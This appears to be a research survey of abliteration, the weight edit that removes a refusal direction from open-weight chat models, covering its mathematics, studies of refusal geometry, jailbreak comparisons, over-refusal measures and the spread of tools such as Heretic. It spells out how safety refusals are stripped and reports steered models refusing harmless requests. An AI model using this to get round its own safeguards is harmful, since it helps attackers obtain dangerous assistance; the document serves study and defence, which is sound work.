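# Abliteration of Open-Weight Language Models and Defences Against It

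## What refusal directions are and how abliteration works

Abliteration is an edit to the weights of a chat model (the numbers the model learned in training) that stops the model from refusing requests. The edit involves estimating a direction in the model's internal activations that carries refusal, then altering the weights, without retraining, so that the model can no longer produce anything along that direction. The result is an ordinary model file. The edited model can still chat, write and code, but it answers many of the harmful requests the original refused. The technique comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) calls that paper's edit "abliteration", and a June 2024 blog post by Maxime Labonne made it popular, according to *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues,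 2026).

Abliteration works only on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because it requires reading the activations inside the running model and overwriting the matrices that produce them. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish such models, and thousands of abliterated copies already circulate, as WXXI News reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Customers cannot abliterate a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because they only exchange text with it and have no access to the weights. Hosting also lets the company filter inputs, limit request rates, monitor use and withdraw access from abusers, as Brugere and colleagues point out. A downloaded model has none of these protections. Its built-in safeguard is the behaviour trained into its weights, which anyone with the file can modify offline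 for as long as they like.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a large body of text, which produces a base model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model may well continue a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more deliberate set of examples, some showing helpful answers to ordinary requests and others showing refusals of harmful ones. Many developers also use preference optimisation, in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. WXXI News describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to refuse.

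Arditi and colleagues infer that the representation behind refusal exists before safety training, which then uses it for refusal. They took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how strongly the activations of the matching base models aligned with it. Although the base models had never learned to refuse, their activations, like those of the chat models, aligned strongly with the direction on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier work with a similar finding on toxic language, in which preference optimisation left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it.

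The base-model result is a correlation, and it does not rule out that safety training also builds something new. But it would explain why such a small edit has such a large effect. If refusal depends on a link between the model's existing ability to recognise harm and its tendency to decline, an edit can remove that link without damaging either.

### Activations, and a concept as a direction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chat models, keeps a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, for every token position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information already at that position. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and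 its value at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers commonly hypothesise that models represent many concepts as directions in this space. Earlier studies have found directions for concepts including truth, sentiment, humour and the language of a text. A direction is usually a mixture of all the entries in the list rather than a single entry. To measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept, researchers take the dot product of the activation with a vector of length one that points along the concept's direction. The result is a single number, the activation's component along that direction.

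Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their estimate is the difference in means:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Here μ(harmful) is the average activation over a set of harmful prompts, at one layer and one token position near the point where the reply begins, and μ(harmless) is the same average over harmless prompts. Averaging cancels out differences between individual prompts, such as topic or phrasing, and the subtraction leaves what separates the two groups as a whole. The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and dividing r by its length gives r̂, which keeps only the direction. One weakness of this method is that r also includes any irrelevant difference between the two groups of prompts.

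### The evidence that one direction carries refusal

A difference between two average activations shows only that the activations differ. To show that the direction affects whether the model refuses, Arditi and colleagues both removed it from the model's activations and added it to them.

The researchers first removed the direction r̂ by setting the component along it to zero at every layer and token position during generation, which is called ablation. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused nearly all of these requests without ablation, but refusals fell and unsafe answers appeared across the 13 models when it was applied. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated as safe dropped from 97% to 15%. In this sense, the direction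 is necessary for most of the models' refusals.

Then they added r to the activations at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. The models normally refuse almost none of these, but with r added they began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga for physical health, saying the information could be dangerous. So the direction is also sufficient to cause refusal, even when the request is harmless.

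Ablation appears to act on the model's decision to refuse rather than merely block stock phrases such as "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a typical refusal sentence word for word, and it did.

The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect in these tests. The researchers allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no neat label. They call their result an existence proof, and others have since disputed whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. It was also unclear how well the finding would apply to later models. Young edited five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release, and counted how many harmful prompts each model still refused. After direction-based edits, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. Some recent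 models therefore keep more of their refusals, but there is no general trend that would make the technique obsolete.

### From an activation to the weights

The arithmetic of ablation is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and that the current activation is h = (5, 0). The component of h along r̂ is

0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

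The part of h that lies along the refusal direction is therefore 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it gives

(5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4).

The new vector has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and the part at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. In a real model, the same subtraction removes one dimension out of thousands, which partly explains why so much else is preserved.

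For any activation h, the operation is h → h − r̂(r̂ᵀh). The term r̂ᵀh is the component of h along r̂ (the 3 in the example), and multiplying it by r̂ gives the part to subtract. The same operation can be written as h → (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged.

Done this way, ablation has to run alongside the model each time it generates text. Abliteration makes it permanent. Layers write to the residual stream by multiplying some input by a matrix W and adding the product, and the edit replaces each such matrix:

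W → (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W

The new matrix does what the old one did, except that its output never has a component along r̂. If every matrix that writes to the stream is edited this way, including the one that sets its initial value, the stream starts without a refusal component and no layer can add one. Arditi and colleagues prove that editing the weights is equivalent to the live intervention, so their results for one hold for the other. The proof leaves out details such as normalisation, however, and Young notes that the edit is weaker in architectures that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, because part of the direction gets through.

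Zero is also not always a normal value for the component along r̂. If harmless prompts have an average component of, say, 1, forcing it to 0 puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore resets the component to its average over harmless prompts, after small early experiments showed a marked loss of performance with plain zeroing. In the example, this means adding back 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.8, −1.6). Both zeroing and resetting to the average are called ablation.

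### Jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning

There were ways to get around refusal before abliteration, and defences against one of them do not automatically help against another.

A prompt jailbreak changes only the model's input. It may be a role-play written by a person or a string of odd characters found by an optimisation algorithm. Once someone has found a jailbreak, using it requires no access to the weights, so it can also work on hosted models. Its effect ends with the conversation. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights, as abliteration does, so the effect persists for everyone who runs a copy of the modified model. But fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers, while abliteration needs only the two sets of prompts.

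The two weight-based methods, abliteration and fine-tuning, require fairly similar amounts of computing. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which took about ten minutes on one high-end processor. Fine-tuning was slightly more thorough. It left no refusal phrases, and the classifier rated 8% of replies as safe, compared with 15% after ablation. The effort in fine-tuning lay in assembling the harmful answers, which abliteration does not need. Young says abliteration now requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor. Because fine-tuning was already well known, Arditi and colleagues judged in 2024 that their method made removing refusals only marginally easier and did not substantially change the risk of releasing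 weights.

They also compared the edit with prompt jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviours. The figures are attack success rates, the percentage of requests that a judge model rated as answered. An algorithm searches for a new optimised suffix for each request.

| Model | No attack | Human-written jailbreaks | Optimised suffix | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt |
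|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | not reported | 78.0 | 79.2 |

For Qwen, one general edit did about as well as a search repeated for every request. For Llama-2, the edit's success depended almost entirely on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Llama-2's default system prompt contains long safety instructions, which the edited models still largely followed. This protection is weak in practice because anyone who runs the model privately can change the system prompt. The prompt's wording alone does not explain the gap between the two models, since the edited Qwen models kept success rates above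 75% when the researchers gave them Llama-2's prompt.

A successful prompt jailbreak appears to reduce, for one input, the same activation component that abliteration removes for all inputs. Yu and colleagues measured how four kinds of successful jailbreak shifted the activations of harmful requests in three models. The shifts pointed away from the refusal direction far more consistently than would be expected by chance. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

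The link to fine-tuning is weaker. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat with its own defences and do not test it, so a good result against abliteration in their work is not evidence that a model resists fine-tuning.

### What the measures count

The oldest way to measure refusal is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute, but it can make harmless replies look unsafe and harmful ones look safe. Arditi and colleagues give examples from their edited models. One model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another, asked about a bomb, gave a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid. A third opened with a refusal phrase but then outlined the harmful plan, so a phrase search would have counted the reply as safe. They therefore report two scores,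 one for refusal phrases and one from a classifier that detects unsafe content.

Most later work relies on a judge, a language model that reads each reply and labels it. How much this improves on keyword matching depends on the judge. Young cites a comparison with human labels that used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a dedicated classifier called WildGuard 0.61, and fine-tuned judge models about 0.81. In Young's own tests of edited models, however, keyword counts matched WildGuard on average, though the two differed by a mean of 7 points on individual models. Small differences between two models on a keyword count therefore deserve little trust.

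Studies of abliteration often report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered after the attack, and retained refusal is the share that the model still refuses after the edit. They may not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor an answer. Both also depend on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues found that the attack success rate of the same edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30% across 12 system prompts, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

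A high attack success rate does not mean that the model's answers are good. In one study that Young cites, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that sound alarming, because a model that refuses too broadly will refuse these first. A defence could block every attack by making the model refuse everything, but the model would then be useless.

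Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, free of gibberish, fragments and endless repetition. Brugere and colleagues also measure what they call directness, the share of replies that answer the question asked. They need both measures because a harm classifier labels a garbled or evasive reply safe if it contains no harmful content, so a harm score alone would count such a reply to a dangerous request as a success. In their tests, one defended model was asked a harmless question about making a replica document for a prank. It announced a document and then repeated a numbered heading, half of it in broken German.

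Such cases occur at the top of the safety rankings. Brugere and colleagues attacked defended versions of eight models and rated harm from 0 to 1. One version of Llama-3.2-1B scored a near-perfect 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. A version of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

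## Whether refusal lies in one direction or many

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction stops most refusals in many open models, but this does not prove that refusal has only one direction. Refusal could depend on several directions at once, so that removing any one of them would stop it. Finding one such direction would therefore reveal little about how many others there are.

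The number of directions that carry refusal affects which defences can work. If a developer trains a model to keep refusing after one particular direction is removed, an attacker can remove a different direction instead, provided that removing it also stops the model refusing. Other developers try to spread refusal over many directions so that removing any one of them doesn't stop the model refusing. This approach assumes that a model can carry refusal in that form. Only tests of the trained models can show whether the training adds directions.

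### Directions found by search

Difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it is poorly suited to finding out whether others exist. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, which normally trains a network's weights, while keeping the model fixed. They optimised the vector so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests but barely change its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

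In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the searched directions worked about as well as difference in means. Ablation gave an attack success rate of 80% with either method on Llama-3 8B, and 77% against 79% on Gemma 2 9B. But ablating the searched directions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 40% less on average, so ablating the difference-in-means direction evidently removes something besides refusal.

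The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They took N vectors at right angles to each other, b₁ to b_N, and considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0.

A cone is the set of vectors formed by adding refusal directions together in varying amounts, or weights. The weights cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction weakens refusal. Two perpendicular directions give a quarter of a plane, and three give the space inside the corner of a room. To check that a cone consisted of refusal directions, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 vectors from it and ablated each separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled vectors failed as the dimension rose. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones. The researchers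 suggest that a wider residual stream has more room for distinct directions. The 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120 entries per activation, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 1,536.

### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

A cone of refusal directions is weaker evidence of many mechanisms than it may seem. Suppose that refusal depended only on the direction (0.71, 0.71). Removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) would halve the activation's component along that direction. If halving it were enough to stop refusals, both vectors would count as refusal directions, even though they are at right angles to each other and refusal depended on only one direction.

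Wollschläger and colleagues searched for and found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each of the two in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Because the two directions are at right angles, removing one cannot change the activations' component along the other at the point of the edit. In later layers, however, ablating either direction changed how strongly the activations expressed the other.

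Ablating one direction can change the component along another, even when the two are at right angles, because each layer computes its output from its input. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along direction v and 1 along direction r, which is at right angles to v, and the next layer adds the component along v to the component along r. Normally the component along r becomes 4. If v has been ablated, the layer adds zero and the component along r stays at 1, which is three quarters lower.

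The researchers propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They added this condition to the search and found several directions independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each raised attack success well above the level for a random vector, though directions found later worked less well than those found earlier.

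The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from removing several of these directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose with each additional direction removed and eventually exceeded that of difference in means, whereas removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no gain. If the independent directions were copies of one mechanism, removing more of them should not keep raising attack success. Prompts can also act on at least one of these directions. Suffixes optimised to suppress it jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

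However, the combined test covers one small model, and every search aimed at the same kind of target reply, which the researchers generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be, and that they may have missed other regions that control refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that require information the model lacks, call for something it can't do, or assume it has a body or feelings. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 categories of refusal, about half concerned with safety or content policy. They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each category, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B.

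The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and a few pairs close to right angles. The typical values are still far above the 0.012 that Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives as the expected cosine between two unrelated directions in a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the spread probably comes from including refusals unrelated to harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared refusal directions only across types of harm and found them much more alike. In Qwen2 7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the others.

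Joad and colleagues next added each direction to the activations while the models answered 200 prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that an unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. On Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. Llama and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen. Refusal rates this high could hide differences between directions, but the researchers report much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at lower strengths. The directions differed in how the refusals were worded. One produced moral disapproval, another short expressions of confusion, and another reminders that the model is not human.

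To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction in the residual stream. Because only a few features are active on any given prompt, it is easier to work out what each one responds to. They selected the features that fired much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small set of these recurred across all 11 categories, while many others were tied to one subject or style, such as legal disclaimers. Combining the selected features closely reproduced the original refusal directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. The analysis covered only Gemma and Llama, at the token just before the reply, and they relied partly on a language model to interpret the features.

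A simplified example shows how a shared core and a tail of category-specific styles could produce refusal directions that differ but have similar effects. Let c be the core, and let a and b be the styles of two categories, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The two refusal directions are then c + a and c + b, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either one increases the component along c, so both cause refusal. However, ablating c + a from an activation equal to c + b leaves b + c/2 − a/2, which still contains half the core.

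The ablation results fit this picture fairly well. Removing a safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. An abliterated model may therefore still refuse some requests without being any safer. In a pooled test, directions from single categories reversed no more than 14% of Gemma's refusals and between 1% and 74% of Qwen's. A single direction estimated from all 11 categories reversed 81% on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. In the simplified example, averaging over many categories would cancel most of the individual styles and leave mainly the core.

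The low single-category figures may be unreliable. The main safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's pooled refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its strong effect on safety refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues reached 79% attack success on the same model with one difference-in-means direction, though they tested only harmful requests. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from a few dozen prompts, so some of the failures may come from poor estimates rather than separate mechanisms.

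### What the two readings explain

If refusal has one main direction, that would explain why a simple average finds it, why removing it works across many kinds of harm, and why steering along different refusal directions has nearly the same effect. The other directions would then be imperfect estimates of the main one, or signals from earlier layers that feed into it. It is harder to explain why ablating several independent directions achieves more than ablating any one of them.

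We would expect both that result and the survival of refusals unrelated to safety if refusal has several mechanisms. On this second reading, it is harder to explain why removing one direction has such a large effect. Several contributions may add up, with the model refusing when their total passes a threshold, so losing one large contribution could be enough to prevent refusal. None of these experiments tests that directly.

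Supporters of either reading can accept that removing one well-estimated direction eliminates most refusals of harmful requests in the models tested, and that different refusals share a large component. They disagree about what remains outside that component. For a defender, the number of directions is less informative than how much refusal survives once the shared component is removed, because adding many minor directions would help little if the model still depended on that component to refuse.

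### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer represents a request as harmful, or because it still does but answers anyway. Yu and colleagues had interpreted ablation the first way, but Zhao and colleagues found evidence for the second by reading activations at two places in the prompt.

Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template, which ends with tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Leaving out the closing template tokens kept the whole request intact but lowered Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, with smaller drops in the other two models. This suggested that much of the refusal signal forms only at those tokens.

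A further test used harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states of answered harmful requests were closer to those of refused harmful requests than to those of answered harmless ones. At the end of the template, they were closer to those of answered harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore mainly reflects harmfulness, and the second mainly reflects refusal. A difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

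Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusal alone cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which the two could have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless instruction, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

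Some jailbreaks work in a similar way. Optimised suffixes and role-play templates often suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and acknowledge that the two signals could be interleaved.

Later work supports the separation between harm recognition and refusal more clearly than it supports the idea that models understand harm deeply. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families and proposes coupling the two directions as a defence. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also measures harm recognition and support for refusal as distinct quantities. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) confirmed the difference between the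 two positions across 15 models. But on reworded prompts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Zhao and colleagues' detector in every model. The harmfulness signal may therefore reflect the wording of a request more than a judgement about its consequences.

The two signals may also have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 7B through training and found that its representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived later stages. But the finished chat model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, a weak resemblance, though above the 0.012 expected of unrelated directions. This qualifies Arditi and colleagues' inference that safety training relies on a representation that already exists. The representation of harm may come from the base model, while most of its link to refusal may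 form later.

### Evidence from abliterated models

These findings suggest that an abliterated model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The geometry supports this, because if the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.1, projecting out the refusal direction leaves 99.5% of the harmfulness direction's length. But this is not proof, because Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments show that later layers can carry the effect of editing one direction into another at right angles to it.

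Zhao and colleagues tested harmful fine-tuning, not abliteration, by training models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal on those requests barely changed.

Reblitz-Richardson did ablate the refusal direction, but measured moral content and moral judgement instead of Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. In OLMo-3, ablation cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero. A simple classifier could still detect moral content in the activations with perfect accuracy, and the model's accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). This is a fairly mild test, because OLMo-3 already refused so little before ablation. In Llama-3.1 8B, ablation cut moral-judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that refusal and moral judgement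 are not cleanly separable, at least in that model.

The most direct evidence comes from Llorente-Saguer (2026), who, according to Mishra and colleagues, recovered a harm direction that survives abliteration but varies with how the activations are combined across tokens. In Mishra and colleagues' own results, readings taken just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. However, the gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse. Abliteration targets that decision, so a detector built on such readings could perform well on the original model and fail on an edited copy.

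## How abliterated models spread on Hugging Face

People who want an abliterated model can download one from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model files, instead of editing a model themselves.

Models without refusals circulated on Hugging Face before abliteration existed. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services that run on language models, traced one service, FreedomGPT, to a model called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, and two others to Pygmalion-13B. Both models were on the site. "Uncensored" loosely describes any model with weak or missing safeguards, so abliterated models are only one kind. Many published counts and anecdotes concern uncensored models in general.

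### From a paper to an automated tool

*Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, which Labonne published on Hugging Face's community blog in June 2024, turned Arditi and colleagues' result into a procedure that hobbyists could follow. Labonne complained that the Llama 3 chat models were "heavily censored". He accepted that refusals help prevent misuse, but thought they made the models less flexible.

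In late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the whole edit. Orr, chief technology officer of the AI security company Alice, reports in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (2026) that about 17,800 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-April 2026, with most of the growth since February. In May, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, according to *Heretic-Tool* (2026), from the German trade site Dr. Web. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

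Abliteration was already cheap, and Heretic removed the need for expertise. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, said in an NPR report carried by WXXI News that the task used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading AI lab.

Orr's team applied Heretic to six model families and gave the edited models 110 dangerous requests. The models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests, and Orr suggests that stronger safety training gives no extra resistance. But Alice has a commercial interest in the threat, six families are too few to establish this, and Young found more resistance in some recent models.

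### How many there are

Estimates of the number of edited models differ mainly because the people making them counted different things. For the most detailed count, published in the peer-reviewed *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". Newer figures come with less explanation. They include NPR's, one from Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and one from NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, repeats the number that Weidmann gave the Financial Times for Heretic alone.

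| Date | Source | What the figure covers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | about 600 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Language models on Hugging Face that match a broad list of search terms | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
| May 2026 | The Insider | Models made with Heretic, by Weidmann's own account | over 3,500 |
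| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face with the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | over 6,500 |
| September 2026 | NCITE | Abliterated models | over 5,000 |

The two NPR figures are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and they imply a tenfold rise in roughly two years. Sokhansanj's figure is higher than the later ones because the search was broad. Its terms included "roleplay", which could match models that nobody had edited to stop them refusing. NCITE's figure is lower than the one NPR had published in May, but NCITE also describes the number as steadily rising, so its count is probably older or more cautious.

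NCITE also found that Hugging Face has more abliterated models than models with safeguards removed by other methods. WXXI News gives no figures for the other methods. The categories also overlap, because several of the most compliant models Sokhansanj tested combined abliteration with fine-tuning. The most compliant was a merge, a model made by combining the weights of other models.

About half of the models in Sokhansanj's data derive from Meta's Llama. The share derived from Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% among models from before March 2025 to 32.1% among later ones. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range graphics card. Waves of new edits seemed to follow major model releases, and growth had slowed by September 2025, when the data end. Sokhansanj attributes the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models to edit. Weidmann released Heretic later,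 so the data don't cover its effect.

### What the counts miss

Hugging Face stores models in folders called repositories, and there are more repositories than distinct models. Uploaders often publish the same edited model again in another file format, or with its weights rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, of which one account held 1,593 and more than half contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. Repositories with rounded weights made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of recorded downloads.

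Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, with no data for about a tenth of the repositories. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and anyone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine has to download it again. The total is also modest for Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2 million models. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads by itself. The same caution applies to Weidmann's claim of over 13 million downloads for models made with Heretic.

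Hugging Face counts leave out models shared elsewhere. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that uncensored models are also available through GitHub and Ollama. Nobody can count the models that people edit privately and don't share. Heretic makes private editing much easier, so the public figures could become less informative even as use grows.

The label "uncensored" is broadly reliable. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones, and used GPT-5 to judge whether they complied. GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300 replies. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The 80.0% is not a success rate for abliteration, because some of the models had been modified in other ways.

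Abliterated models can still refuse some harmful requests, so NCITE goes too far in describing them as having no guardrails at all. Stokel-Walker reports that an uploader advertising an abliterated version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 claims only to have reduced its refusals of harmful requests to 7.5%.

### Known uses

A model that runs on someone's own computer sends no record of its use to any company, so evidence about what people do with these models is patchy. Research and security testing are the best-documented uses. Alice, NCITE and Sokhansanj have run edited models to study the risks. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some cybersecurity firms value them for red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers to find weaknesses, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Police use is less certain. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's senior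 scientist, said only that law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

There is good evidence that criminals use uncensored models in general. *Malla* identified the models behind several malicious services, but the study appeared before anyone had abliterated a model. For abliterated models in particular, the evidence of harmful or disputed uses consists mostly of online posts, which WXXI News labels anecdotal:

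- Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography.
- On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around a model's safeguards in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Alice found the exchange, which does not show that anyone followed the advice.
- In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, reported the post. Its author may not have used an abliterated model, or may have invented the story.

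In *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security cites an NCITE finding that extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models, but it gives no numbers.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools generally, and an attacker does not necessarily need an edited model. WXXI News notes that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots that still had their safeguards.

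### The argument over sharing edited models

Over-refusal is one motive for removing safeguards. Ordinary users complain about it, and Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) argues that guardrails hamper many models in security work. A defender's question about a software flaw can look much like an attacker's. Over-refusal is a good reason to make refusals more accurate, but a weaker reason to share abliterated models, because abliteration removes justified refusals along with mistaken ones.

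Weidmann's case would hold even if models made no mistakes. He compares a language model to a search engine and says that criminals use models because models are tools. He objects mainly to a "very small set of entities", the large AI companies, deciding what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent.

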